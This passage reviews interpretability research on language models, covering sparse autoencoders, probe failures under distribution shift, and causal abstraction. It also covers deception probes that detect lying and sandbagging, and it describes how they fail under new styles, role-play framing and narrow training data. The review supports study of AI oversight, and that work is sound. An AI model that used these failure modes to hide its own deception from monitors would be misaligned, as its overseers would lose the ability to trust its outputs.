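Researchers can test each latent by changing it and observing the output. If the output doesn't change, the pattern the latent captures probably comes from the data. These interventions can filter out many irrelevant latents, but they are less good at finding the model's exact variables. A direction close to the right one will often have much the same effect, and the researcher may not know exactly what a correct intervention should do to the output.

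Defenders of sparse autoencoders also question whether exact variables are necessary. They argue that any account of a model in English is a translation, because the model doesn't compute in English. If a researcher finds latents for "red square" and "red circle", and these are the only red things in the data, adding up their effects gives the effect of "red". Critics answer that the same is true of individual neurons, which together contain everything in the activation and can always be combined later. The defenders' best answer is that latents are much easier to interpret than neurons. The strength of this answer depends on how many latents mean what their labels suggest, and absorption casts doubt on the labels.

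Sparse autoencoders sometimes keep concepts separate instead of merging them. Suppose two independent groups of concepts each have k members active at a time. Giving each concept its own latent takes 2k active latents, while giving each pair its own latent takes k². With one colour and one shape, that is two against one, so the pairs are sparser. With three active in each group, it is six against nine, so the separate concepts are sparser. Optimising for sparsity can therefore recover the separate concepts, but whether it does depends on how often concepts occur together in the data.

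The critics propose giving the methods more information about the model, such as its weights, activations from several layers, or the effect of each latent on the output. They don't regard the argument as proof that studying activations is hopeless. Transcoders already use some of this information, because they have to reproduce what a block does. But if a block only rotates a curve that came from the data, a transcoder can still split the curve into dozens of latents and match each piece to its rotated copy.

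## Whether interpretations still hold on new inputs

Researchers fit probes, steering vectors and dictionaries by running texts through the model, and the result depends on which texts they use. Low average error on one input distribution therefore doesn't guarantee low error on another, for a probe or for the model itself. Underspecification is also a problem for probes, because many probe vectors can fit the same training examples.

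Researchers have known about this problem since at least 2021, when Bolukbasi and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" for BERT. Friedman and colleagues later described such illusions in simplified versions of models. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites both papers as showing that a representation may not keep its expected meaning on a different input distribution. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) recounts a simple case from Levinstein and Herrmann (2024), who found that probes for true statements misclassified the negations of statements they were trained on.

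### Three causes of failure

Narrow training data can be enough to reverse a probe's answers. Suppose a model has one direction for lying and another for writing curtly, and represents curtness twice as strongly. In the training data the model is curt whenever it lies and never otherwise, so every lie has the activation (1, 2) and every honest answer (−1, −2). Logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights then finds a probe vector proportional to (1, 2). A chatty lie has the activation (1, −2) and gets the score

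1 × 1 + 2 × (−2) = −3,

so the probe confidently classifies it as honest. The vector (1, 0) would have been right every time, but nothing in the training data favoured it.

A linear probe can also fail because the model doesn't represent a concept linearly. If the model stores the days of the week on a circle, no linear probe can separate Monday and Thursday from the other five days, however varied its training data is.

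The model may also change its representation with context. Suppose one direction has the value 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones in ordinary conversation, and the reverse when the model plays a certain character. A linear probe can work perfectly within either context. But if the model stores the truth nowhere else, no single linear probe works in both, because whether a statement is true is the product of two features, the value along this direction and the context. Linear probes couldn't find the black discs in Othello for the same reason.

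These causes look alike to someone who only sees an old probe fail on new inputs. Training further probes can separate them, provided the researcher tests each one on held-out examples:

| Probe | Narrow training data | Wrong linear assumption | Representation changes with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, trained on the old inputs and tested on the new | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Linear, trained on the new inputs | Works | Fails | Works |
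| One linear probe trained on both | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Nonlinear, trained on both | Works | Works | Works if the activation also reveals the context |

If even the nonlinear probe fails, the information may be missing from that activation. A probe trained on the new inputs may succeed by learning a new shortcut, so the most convincing test uses a kind of input that appeared in neither training set.

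### Factuality over a conversation

Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied what happens to a factuality direction during a conversation, mainly using the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's open model Gemma 3. They wrote yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", ran the model on each question with each possible answer, and recorded the activation at the word "Yes" or "No". They then trained a logistic regression on these activations to predict whether the answer was factual. Because they supplied both answers, they could also see how the model represented the one it would not have given.

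They summarised the results in a margin score. If φ(q, a) is the probe's score for answer a to question q, and a⁺ and a⁻ are the factual and non-factual answers, then

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)],

summed over all the questions. If "No" scores 3 and "Yes" scores −2 on the question about sound, that question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores change to −1 and 2, it subtracts 3. The margin doesn't register a shift that affects both answers equally, although such a shift could push both across the threshold of a working lie detector. One of the conversations in the study did lower the scores of factual and non-factual answers alike.

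In a preliminary test, Lampinen and colleagues told the model that it was "opposite day" and added two examples of wrong answers. The factuality direction they had fitted without this prompt soon reversed, so that non-factual answers scored higher than factual ones. A direction for ethics also reversed. One explanation is that these directions had only tracked the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. The researchers therefore fitted a new factuality direction on questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, so that it had to pick out the true answer in both cases.

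They then replayed two conversations. One, from earlier research, was about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model praises the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. The new direction continued to separate true from false answers to generic questions. On questions about the topic of the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences), the margin became negative. The model's own answers changed in a similar way:

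| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% correct | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | Not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | Not reported | Not reported | 0% |

What counts as a correct answer about machine consciousness is debatable, which is one reason the chakras conversation is useful.

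A conversation with Gemma itself had a similar effect, so the reversal didn't depend on the model reading somebody else's words. When the researchers replayed an argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the representations flipped back and forth as the speaker changed. Science-fiction stories changed them much less. A story about a civilisation inside the sun had very little effect, and one about a conscious language model had somewhat more.

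Adding a final exchange in which the model criticises its earlier claims about chakras partly restored the margin, but did not bring it above zero. Unexpectedly, it also reduced the margin on generic facts, though accuracy on them stayed at 94.8%.

The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and barely present in the 4-billion one. The researchers reproduced the opposite-day result in Qwen3 14B, a model from another developer. They couldn't use Qwen for the longer conversations because it answered the consciousness questions little better than chance even with no preceding conversation. They also tried Contrast-Consistent Search, which searches without labels for a direction that is consistent across "yes" and "no" answers. In long conversations, this method often did worse than chance even on generic facts.

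Steering was unreliable too. The researchers fitted a separate direction at the token before the answer, where it predicted whether the model would say "Yes". Adding this direction without a conversation made "Yes" more likely. After the chakras conversation it made "No" more likely, but after the consciousness conversation it worked roughly as intended. A check that succeeds in one long conversation can therefore fail in another. Because the experiment used a different direction at a different token, it doesn't show whether the factuality direction influences the model's answers.

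### Did the direction change its meaning?

Perhaps the direction meant "true" at the start of the chakras conversation and "false" by the end. It is at least as plausible that it never meant "true". It may have meant something like "true according to the character the model is playing".

This second reading fits most of the results. On opposite day, the character knows the truth and says the reverse as a game. In the chakras conversation, the character sincerely believes the claims about chakras but has no reason to doubt that sound can't cross a vacuum. In the argument about consciousness, the character changes with each speaker, whereas a model that has told a story is still an assistant that tells stories. Lampinen and colleagues also favour role-play over a change in the model's underlying knowledge as the explanation.

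The opposite-day control couldn't have separated the two readings, because truth and the character's beliefs agree in all of its training examples. A developer who wants a lie detector needs to know whether some other direction tracks the truth throughout. Lampinen and colleagues can't tell whether one does, because they fitted their probes only on generic questions. The decisive experiment would be to train a single linear probe on topic questions from many such conversations and test it on new ones. If the probe worked, the original failure would have come from narrow training data. If it failed while separate probes worked in each conversation, the representation would depend on context.

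In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) made part of this comparison for models told to lie. They subtracted the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones, separately for honest and lying prompts. The two difference vectors were roughly parallel in the layers where true and false statements first became separable. In later layers they pointed in nearly opposite directions, although linear classifiers could still separate true statements from false ones under either prompt. The pattern held across many wordings of the instruction and when the researchers told the model to agree with a user's false opinion.

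A single direction can separate true from false in two cases even when their difference vectors are nearly opposite. If the difference between true and false is (3, 1) under honest prompts and (−3, 1) under lying prompts, the cosine similarity is −0.8. But the second entry is higher for true statements under both, so a probe could read only that entry. Lampinen and colleagues' second factuality direction, which had to work on opposite day, relied on something similar.

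Reading an earlier layer might therefore avoid the reversal when a model has instructions to lie. This looks less promising for the conversations, where the margin on topic questions was already reversed in the first layers where the probe could reliably read factuality, about a third of the way through the network.

Yang and colleagues also looked for the cause of the rotation. They copied the activations of a few attention components from runs where the model lied into runs where it was honest, which both changed the model's answers and rotated its factuality direction. They take this as evidence that the two changes have a common cause, but not as proof that the rotation produces the lie.

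### Probes for deception

Natarajan and colleagues tested whether one probe can detect many kinds of deception. They trained probes on a model's activations while it processed the same simple true statements under two system prompts, one telling it to be honest and the other to be deceptive. They left out the last five tokens. The probes therefore had to detect the effect of the instruction rather than a falsehood. They then tested the probes on ten datasets of Gemma 2 9B's own answers in more complex situations, such as lying under pressure and deliberately underperforming.

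The researchers measured performance by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random deceptive answer above a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a lower value means the probe tends to score honest answers higher than deceptive ones. The standard pair of prompts gave an average AUC of 0.689, and the best single probe from 57 other pairs gave 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each dataset, from 23 that targeted particular kinds of deception or served as controls, gave 0.797. This last figure is inflated because the researchers chose each probe after seeing its results.

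The choice of prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in performance among 2,000 probes, while the choice of factual statements explained only 2.5%. Adding more facts would therefore have been a poor way to broaden the training data. The standard probe scored 0.374 on a dataset in which models contradict facts they have learned, compared with 0.697 for a probe trained with prompts about dishonesty under pressure.

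Probes trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations for those nine therefore contained a linear signal, though it may have included cues specific to each dataset. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that organisations should match probes to the threats they care about. But they trained all their candidate probes on simple facts, so the results don't rule out that a single probe trained on a broad mixture of deceptive behaviour could work across threats.

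Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, come closer to isolating the effect of narrow training data. They trained a probe on role-play scenarios in Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on reports of insider trading and on sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. They also split the activations into principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the role-play activations varied most, and looked for a subset of the top 100 on which the probe transferred better:

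| Probe | AUC on insider trading reports | AUC on sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play, full activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen with labels from the new data | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the new data | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The last row shows that a linear probe could detect the distinction on the new data, so the representation of deception was still linear. The row above it shows that weights learned from role-play could nearly match that performance if most components were left out, so the representation had not changed completely. The original probe had put its weight mainly on components that did not help on the new data.

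Finding the right components required labels from the new data, which a developer wouldn't have for an unforeseen kind of deception. Without these labels, the language model chose components using descriptions of what each seemed to encode. This closed 78% of the gap on insider trading but only 25% on sandbagging, the less familiar case.

Another way to narrow the search is to build the components from characters. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) had small Llama models answer as characters such as a spin doctor or a whistleblower, then trained probes on the main directions that distinguished the characters. These probes transferred better between most pairs of datasets than probes trained on the full activations, though some did worse on the dataset they were trained on. Datasets on sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user,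 fell into two groups, and probes transferred poorly between the groups, so a single named behaviour may need more than one detector.

### New styles and new layers

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes on Gemma 3 models that answered factual questions under honest or deceptive system prompts. The probes were almost perfect on data similar to their training data, with AUCs of at least 0.998 for models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Nonlinear probes did hardly any better, so the linear assumption wasn't limiting performance. Kumar then had the models answer in eight styles, including pirate and robot. The average AUC for the largest model fell to 0.485, no better than guessing.

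When Kumar added four of the styles to the training data, the probe for the largest model scored 0.983 on the other four. Kumar concludes that narrow training data caused the entire failure. However, this second experiment also moved the probe from layer 27 to layer 34, where a probe trained without the extra styles already scored 0.921 on the same four. Most of the recovery from 0.485 therefore came with the change of layer. The varied data helped raise the score from 0.921 to 0.983, and may also have helped in choosing the better layer.

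It is also unclear what the improved probe detects. In 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" examples, the model had ignored its instructions and given the correct answer. Kumar compared these examples with successful lies in two models, and the original probes detected both equally well. They seem to have responded to the instruction to deceive, or its effects on the model, whether or not the model lied. Such a probe might be useful for spotting deceptive intent, but a model that deceives on its own initiative has been given no such instruction for the probe to detect.

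Transfer between kinds of deception remained poor. In the largest model, a probe trained on the factual questions had an AUC of 0.147 on answers that contradicted the model's beliefs, so it ranked most pairs in the wrong order. Retraining probes at the layer that worked best for the new kind of deception didn't help on average.

Kumar treats the transfer results, and the finding that the first principal component alone gave AUCs of only 0.61 to 0.80, as evidence against a single deception direction. The transfer results are relevant, but the principal component finding isn't, because the direction in which activations vary most needn't be the one that separates lies from honest answers. The full linear probe also uses a single direction, and it was almost perfect.

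### When the model changes

Developers often replace models, so a probe may be used on a new model as well as on new inputs. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests in four base models, which have had only their initial training. He then applied the probes unchanged to two successors of each base model: the developer's chat model and a distilled model trained on reasoning written by a stronger model.

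The training prompts came from XSTest, a set of 450 requests in which safe and unsafe questions share alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process and how to kill a person. In the successors, the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17° to 35°. But the probes' AUCs changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on held-out kinds of XSTest prompts, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on a separate benchmark, OR-Bench.

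An old probe can still capture most of the separation between safe and unsafe prompts after the direction separating them rotates moderately. If the prompts formed two equal round clouds and this direction rotated by an angle θ, the probe would keep a fraction cos θ of the available separation, or 87% at 30°. The probes on the distilled models kept 88% to 98%, more than the 82% to 86% expected from their angles, probably because part of the rotation was in directions that the probes ignore. Directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", rotated by similar amounts, so the angle is weak evidence of whether a particular probe still works.

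The probes transferred less well to new prompts than to new models. On XSTest, the probes on the base models scored between 0.878 and 0.931, compared with 0.728 for the best classifier that saw only the text. On OR-Bench, they scored between 0.669 and 0.840, compared with 0.640 for the best text-only classifier, so for one model the probe lost almost all of its advantage.

At their default threshold, these probes flagged 59% to 81% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions. But they also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous (38% to 68% on the distilled models). Changing the threshold didn't easily solve this, because a threshold that caught 90% of unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts.

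Tsatsos infers that the probes respond partly to whether a prompt looks harmful. Narrow training data is a plausible cause, since OR-Bench's harmless prompts were written in a different way from those used in training. But he didn't train probes on OR-Bench, so a linear probe might perform poorly there even if trained on suitable examples.

### Steering vectors

A steering vector can fail even when the input distribution hasn't changed. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes earlier work by Tan and colleagues in which vectors had the intended effect on average but had no effect, or the opposite effect, on some inputs. The vectors' reliability depended on the behaviour, and they worked less well when the prompts changed.

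Braun studied 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about behaviour and personality in Llama 2 7B Chat. He made each steering vector by averaging the differences between activations for answers that showed a behaviour and answers that didn't. Steering was more reliable when the individual differences pointed in similar directions, and also when the two groups of activations were well separated along the vector.

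Agreement matters because the vector is an average of the differences across examples. If the differences for nine examples point one way and the tenth points the other way, the average points the same way as the nine, and steering with it moves the tenth in the wrong direction. A developer can therefore check for disagreement before using a vector, without running steering experiments. This check covers only the kinds of examples in the training set, so a developer who ran it would have had no warning about the chakras conversation.

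Braun suggests that unreliable vectors are poor linear approximations of nonlinear representations. That would explain the disagreement, but so would a dataset that mixes several behaviours, each with its own direction. Fitting separate vectors to subsets of the data would help distinguish these explanations. Braun also found that seven kinds of training prompt produced vectors with distinct directions but similar overall performance. A vector that works is therefore not necessarily the model's own representation of the behaviour.

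### Dictionaries

A probe built on a sparse autoencoder's latents can still have these problems because it learns from particular labelled examples, even though researchers train the autoencoder itself on large amounts of general text. In 2025, Google DeepMind's safety researchers published negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks and made the method a lower priority. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as showing that sparse-autoencoder features did worse than ordinary methods on data from a shifted distribution. Kantamneni and colleagues had also found no general advantage for latents when the training data were scarce or mislabelled.

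The dictionary also depends on its training text. Lim and colleagues start from the directions in which activations are largest on average. If new text changes those directions, a dictionary fitted to the old directions misses part of each activation. In the simplest case, all activations lie along one line, and the new text rotates that line by an angle θ. Projecting the new activations onto the old line loses sin²θ of their squared length, which is 3% at 10° and 25% at 30°.

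For larger subspaces, Lim and colleagues measure the mismatch by the distance Δ between the dictionary's main subspace and the one that the new activations use. They prove that the extra loss from projecting onto the wrong subspace lies between two multiples of Δ²:

(γ/2) · Δ² ≤ extra loss ≤ (β/2) · Δ².

Here γ is the difference in average squared size between the weakest direction inside the new subspace and the strongest one outside it, and β is the difference between the strongest and weakest directions overall. If γ is greater than zero, any mismatch adds some error.

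Their remedy rotates the dictionary towards the new subspace and then refits the latents' directions, using about 2,000 activations from the new text and no labels. They tested it on GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B with recent web pages, financial filings and prompts designed to cause false answers. On those prompts, replacing a GPT-2 block's real output with the original transcoder's reconstruction changed the model's prediction error by 0.0473, compared with 0.0014 for the adapted transcoder. After adaptation, the most active latents also had more influence on the output.

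In that experiment, however, rotation alone removed the whole mismatch but reduced the latents' measured influence from 0.74 to 0.44. A good geometric fit therefore doesn't ensure that a dictionary describes what the model uses. The comparison also doesn't isolate the damage done by the new text, since refitting a dictionary to any particular kind of text might improve it on that text.

A dictionary trained on one version of a model can still work well on another. Tsatsos describes a test by Kissane and colleagues in which a dictionary trained on the base version of Mistral 7B preserved 98.85% of the chat version's performance at predicting text, compared with 99.01% for a dictionary trained on the chat version itself. The same approach worked poorly for an early 2-billion-parameter Gemma. In a later study by Galichin and colleagues, reconstructions were only 7% to 8% worse after such a transfer,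 but the latents were active in different patterns.

Good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that the old descriptions of the latents still apply. Adapting a dictionary can change a latent's effect on the output while leaving its activity the same. On a GPT-2 prompt whose next word was "American", Lim and colleagues compared the same three latents, at the same strengths, before and after adaptation. The latents' combined contribution to words for nationalities, relative to other words, rose from −0.55 to +1.39. Any labels based on those latents' effect on the output would have to be redone.

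## What happens when the linear assumption is dropped or replaced

A latent can keep its label while its effect on the output changes, so some researchers use a harder test. They write down a complete algorithm for a task and check whether changing a value inside the network has the same effect as changing the matching value in the algorithm. If it always does, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. This definition doesn't require the network to store these values as directions. But *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without the linear assumption or a similar one, almost any network can pass the test for any algorithm.

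### Two equalities and a swap

Sutter and colleagues mainly use a task with four objects, x₁ to x₄. The network has to decide whether

(x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄).

Given two pairs, the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. One algorithm computes whether the first pair matches (E₁) and whether the second pair matches (E₂), then compares the two results. Another stores only E₁ and does everything else in a single step. Both algorithms give the right answer on every input, so no input-output test could show which one a network uses.

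Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, match a small network to the algorithm with both E₁ and E₂ by hand. In a simplified version of their example, every input is 0 or 1 and the first layer has four neurons:

max(0, x₁ − x₂), max(0, x₂ − x₁), max(0, x₃ − x₄), max(0, x₄ − x₃).

The rest of the network outputs "true" if the first two neurons have the same sum as the last two. The first two are both zero exactly when x₁ = x₂, so they are a natural counterpart to E₁.

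We can test this correspondence with the base input (1, 1, 0, 1) and the source input (0, 1, 0, 0). The base input produces the activation (0, 0, 0, 1), and the network outputs "false". The source input produces the activation (0, 1, 0, 0). Copying the first two values of the source activation into the base activation gives (0, 1, 0, 1) and changes the output to "true". The algorithm's output changes in the same way when E₁ switches from "match" to "no match", because neither pair then matches. Researchers call this kind of swap an interchange intervention.

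### Learning where the values are

Trained networks rarely store each variable in its own neurons. Suppose E₁ and E₂ are 1 for a match and −1 otherwise, and two neurons store them as (E₁ − E₂)/√2 and (E₁ + E₂)/√2. A base with E₁ = 1 and E₂ = −1 has the activation (1.41, 0), and a source with E₁ = −1 and E₂ = 1 has (−1.41, 0). Copying the first neuron's value from the source to the base changes both variables, and copying the second's changes neither. But if a researcher rotates the layer's activations by 45°, E₁ and E₂ each get their own coordinate, and the researcher can swap E₁ alone.

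Distributed alignment search finds a suitable rotation by trial and error:

1. The researcher chooses an algorithm, a layer of the network, and the number of coordinates that each variable may occupy.
2. An alignment map φ converts the base and source activations into new coordinates. It has to be reversible.
3. The researcher replaces the base's coordinates for one variable with the source's, converts the result back with φ⁻¹, and runs the rest of the network.
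4. Gradient descent adjusts φ so that the network becomes more likely to give the output that the algorithm predicts. As *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) explains, the network and the algorithm both stay fixed.
5. On new pairs of inputs, the researcher counts how often the output after a swap agrees with the algorithm. This share is the interchange intervention accuracy, or swap accuracy for short.

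*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced the method and reported perfect alignments for simple equality and for lexical entailment, a relation between the meanings of two words. The representation of entailment could be broken down into parts that identified the individual words, but the representation of equality could not. It was therefore unclear, despite the perfect score, whether the network had a variable for entailment itself. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended the method to learn how many coordinates each variable needs and applied it to the language model Alpaca.

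These studies used rotations, and *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) points out that a rotation yields only linear features, whose values are the activation's projections onto a line. In practice, causal abstraction has therefore mostly relied on the same assumption as linear probes.

### Any network, any algorithm

Sutter and colleagues asked what happens if φ can be any reversible function. They proved that a map with perfect swap accuracy exists for any network and any algorithm that meet five conditions:

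- One can number the possible inputs, as one can with texts and digital images.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would make the rest of the network produce it.
- The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
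- The network does the task correctly.

The proof relies on having the map φ perform the algorithm's computation. Each input gets a number, and φ maps input 17 to (0.17, 0.17) and input 42 to (0.42, 0.42), so each coordinate identifies the whole input. If the first coordinate stands for E₁, swapping it from input 42 into input 17 gives (0.42, 0.17).

The network never produces these coordinates by itself, because its own two coordinates always agree, so we can choose which activation the map assigns to them. We can look up what the algorithm would answer for input 17 with E₁ taken from input 42, choose an activation that makes the network give this answer, and do the same for every other pair of inputs. The network only has to keep its inputs distinct and be able to produce each answer, and it needn't compute E₁ at all.

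Most of the conditions are plausible for language models. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, transformers with random parameters almost surely give different inputs different activations. The condition on outputs can fail because some networks can't produce every token in their vocabulary, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this is rare in practice.

Philosophers of mind had faced a similar problem. Geiger and colleagues describe early accounts in which a physical system implements a computation if some mapping links the system's states to the computation's. "Triviality arguments" convinced many philosophers that this condition was too easy to satisfy. Causal abstraction was supposed to be stricter because it also covers what would happen under interventions, but the theorem shows that a sufficiently flexible map can satisfy that requirement too.

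### What flexible maps find in practice

The theorem establishes only that a suitable map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether training can find one. Their main network had three layers of 16 neurons and did the two-equality task almost perfectly. They compared linear maps with nonlinear ones implemented as reversible neural networks.

With linear maps, swap accuracy for E₁ and E₂ fell substantially in the third layer, as in earlier work. A researcher might infer that the network had already used these values by then and no longer stored them in an accessible form. But with nonlinear maps, swap accuracy was almost perfect in every layer. The most complex maps also exceeded 80% accuracy on untrained networks with random parameters.

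The next experiments used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences such as "Ana and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave a drink to", where the answer is "Ana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. Swapping its value should change the answer to the other name.

Only the two larger models learned this task, but with a nonlinear map, swap accuracy was essentially perfect for random models of every size. A nonlinear map could also align the two smaller models after training, though less accurately, even though they never learned the task. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but a sufficiently complex map worked almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. Simpler nonlinear maps became perfect only later in training, and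 linear maps came close only at the end.

These results go beyond the theorem, which requires the network to do the task. This is probably because the network's own ability matters for runs without a swap, while the training and test examples all involve swaps. After a swap, the map can steer the network towards an answer it would never have reached from the text.

Sutter and colleagues also trained networks to use a known algorithm. The task combined three comparisons, A, B and C, and two algorithms with different intermediate values solve it:

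(A and B) or (B and C), and B and (A or C).

When the researchers trained a network to use the formula on the left, a linear map at its second layer gave that formula a perfect score and the one on the right about 75%. When they trained a network to use the formula on the right, the one on the left scored about 65%. The linear maps therefore identified the algorithm each network was trained to use. With nonlinear maps, the differences in score almost completely disappeared, so those maps couldn't identify it.

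Flexible maps did not work for every algorithm. For one that copies the whole of x₁ into its only variable, swap accuracy stayed around 50%, no better than guessing. Maps trained on 1.28 million swaps scored no more than 55% even on their training data. Maps trained on only 1,000 swaps scored over 99% on those same swaps, probably because they had memorised them. The map in the proof may be too complicated for a neural network of this size to learn.

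### The dilemma and the older dispute over probes

Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a network stores in another form, such as the days of the week arranged in a circle, but allowing any map lets them find whatever they look for. Sutter and colleagues call this the nonlinear representation dilemma, and they know of no principled rule for how much complexity to allow.

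For the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps rose as the model improved at the task. Sutter and colleagues find it intuitive that this favours linear maps, but say they can't justify it formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so even they may have learned part of the task. The researchers suggest using linear maps where there is reason to think the relevant features are linear, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity case by case.

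Researchers have also disagreed about how powerful a probe should be. If no two texts produce the same activation, the activation contains all the information in the text, and a powerful enough probe can extract any feature that a reader could work out from the text. We then learn little about the network when the probe succeeds. But a weak probe may fail to find a feature that the network uses.

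Several groups proposed ways to handle this:

- Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained the same probe on a control task with random labels, to see how much it could memorise. A probe that scores 97% on grammar and 70% on random labels is more convincing than one that scores 98% and 95%.
- Pimentel and colleagues (2020) measured how accuracy rises with complexity, instead of reporting a single probe.
- Voita and Titov (2020) counted the information needed to describe the labels with the probe's help, which penalises a probe that needs many examples or a complicated rule.
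- Burns and colleagues (2023) searched for features without labels, so there were no labels to memorise.

These methods show the trade-off but don't determine where to stop. Sutter and colleagues conclude that the field never settled the question. Arora and colleagues (2024) have since adapted Hewitt and Liang's control to causal abstraction, and random networks can serve as a similar control. If a map scores equally well on a trained network and a random one, its score is not evidence of what training produced.

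### Testing the map on new inputs

The most natural reply to the theorem is that its map is an extreme case of overfitting. A map that stores the answer for every pair of inputs would fail on a new pair, so perhaps researchers need only require a map to work on inputs it wasn't trained on. Geiger and colleagues also argue that the question of which mappings to allow is best studied in connection with generalisation and prediction.

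One of Sutter and colleagues' own experiments supports this reply. In their main Pythia experiments, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. When they tested with entirely different names, even complex maps could no longer align the algorithm with the random model, which showed that the earlier match was false. With the trained 410-million-parameter model, the nonlinear map still worked perfectly and the linear map did reasonably well.

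But the maps for the random model had already passed a test on new sentences. They failed only when the researchers, suspecting that the maps relied on the names in the sentences, changed those names. Swap accuracy is an average over pairs of inputs from some distribution, so, like a benchmark score, it can miss failures on inputs outside that distribution.

New inputs also don't always reveal a false match. In the two-equality task, the inputs are lists of random numbers, so practically every test input is new, yet the maps for random networks still exceeded 80%. The networks trained on a known algorithm are a harder case for the reply because they had learned the task, and the nonlinear maps still matched each of them to both the right algorithm and the wrong one on new inputs.

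Unlike the map in the proof, a map that generalises must use some regularity in the network's activations. But the network itself may not use this regularity in the way the algorithm describes.

### Parasite features

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that linear maps can create the same kind of false match. Their example is an invented grammar rule under which "the man" takes a singular verb and "the woman" takes a plural one. No competent English model follows this rule, so a good method shouldn't find it in one.

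Suppose a layer's activation consists of two numbers. The first is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman. The second is −1 for a singular subject, and the later layers choose the verb based only on whether this second number is below or above zero. "The man" has the activation (−1, −1) and "the woman" has (1, −1), so the model correctly gives both a singular verb.

An alignment map can turn each activation (g, n) into (g, n − g). This map is linear and reversible, and it turns the man into (−1, 0) and the woman into (1, −2). Replacing the man's first coordinate with the woman's gives (1, 0), and converting this back gives (1, 1). The second coordinate is now above zero, so the model chooses a plural verb. A swap in the other direction keeps the verb singular. Both results fit the invented rule, although the model doesn't use gender to choose the number of the verb.

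Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. The map has joined a direction that distinguishes the inputs to a direction that changes the output, so the swap carries information from one to the other along a path the model doesn't use.

Restricting the map to rotations helps but doesn't rule this out. In the toy layer, the man and the woman are two units apart. A rotation can turn at most half of that distance into a change in the second number, which moves the man from −1 to 0, the boundary between singular and plural. A larger distance would take him across it. The 2026 paper proves that parasite features can exist under general linear maps if the two directions separate the activations clearly enough, and under rotations if stricter conditions hold.

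The researchers found such features in real models by using a map slightly more flexible than a rotation. They rotated the activation, then allowed any reversible linear map on only two of its coordinates. Swapping values with this map made Pythia-1B follow the invented rule, with strong effects on held-out sentences.

The second example is more worrying because the proposed algorithm is reasonable. To add 27 and 64, one adds 7 and 4, writes down 1 and carries 1 to the tens. A benchmark for interpretability methods had suggested that language models might have a variable for this carry. Rotations had failed to find the variable in Llama 3.1 8B, which adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, but the slightly more flexible map found it. Swapping in "no carry" from another sum lowered the model's answer from 91 to 81, as the algorithm predicts.

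Judged by swap accuracy alone, this would look like a success that rotations had missed, so Sutter and colleagues moved the activation to many points in the two-dimensional space and recorded the model's answers. One diagonal separated the sums with a carry from those without, and moving along the perpendicular diagonal changed the answer by 10. All the original sums lay in the region where the answer stayed the same. For real subject-verb agreement, by contrast, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.

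When they removed the two dimensions completely, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. The model evidently doesn't depend much on the two dimensions, although it might normally use them and compensate when they are gone. The researchers also linked the same carry signal to changes other than 10, which no sensible method of addition would need.

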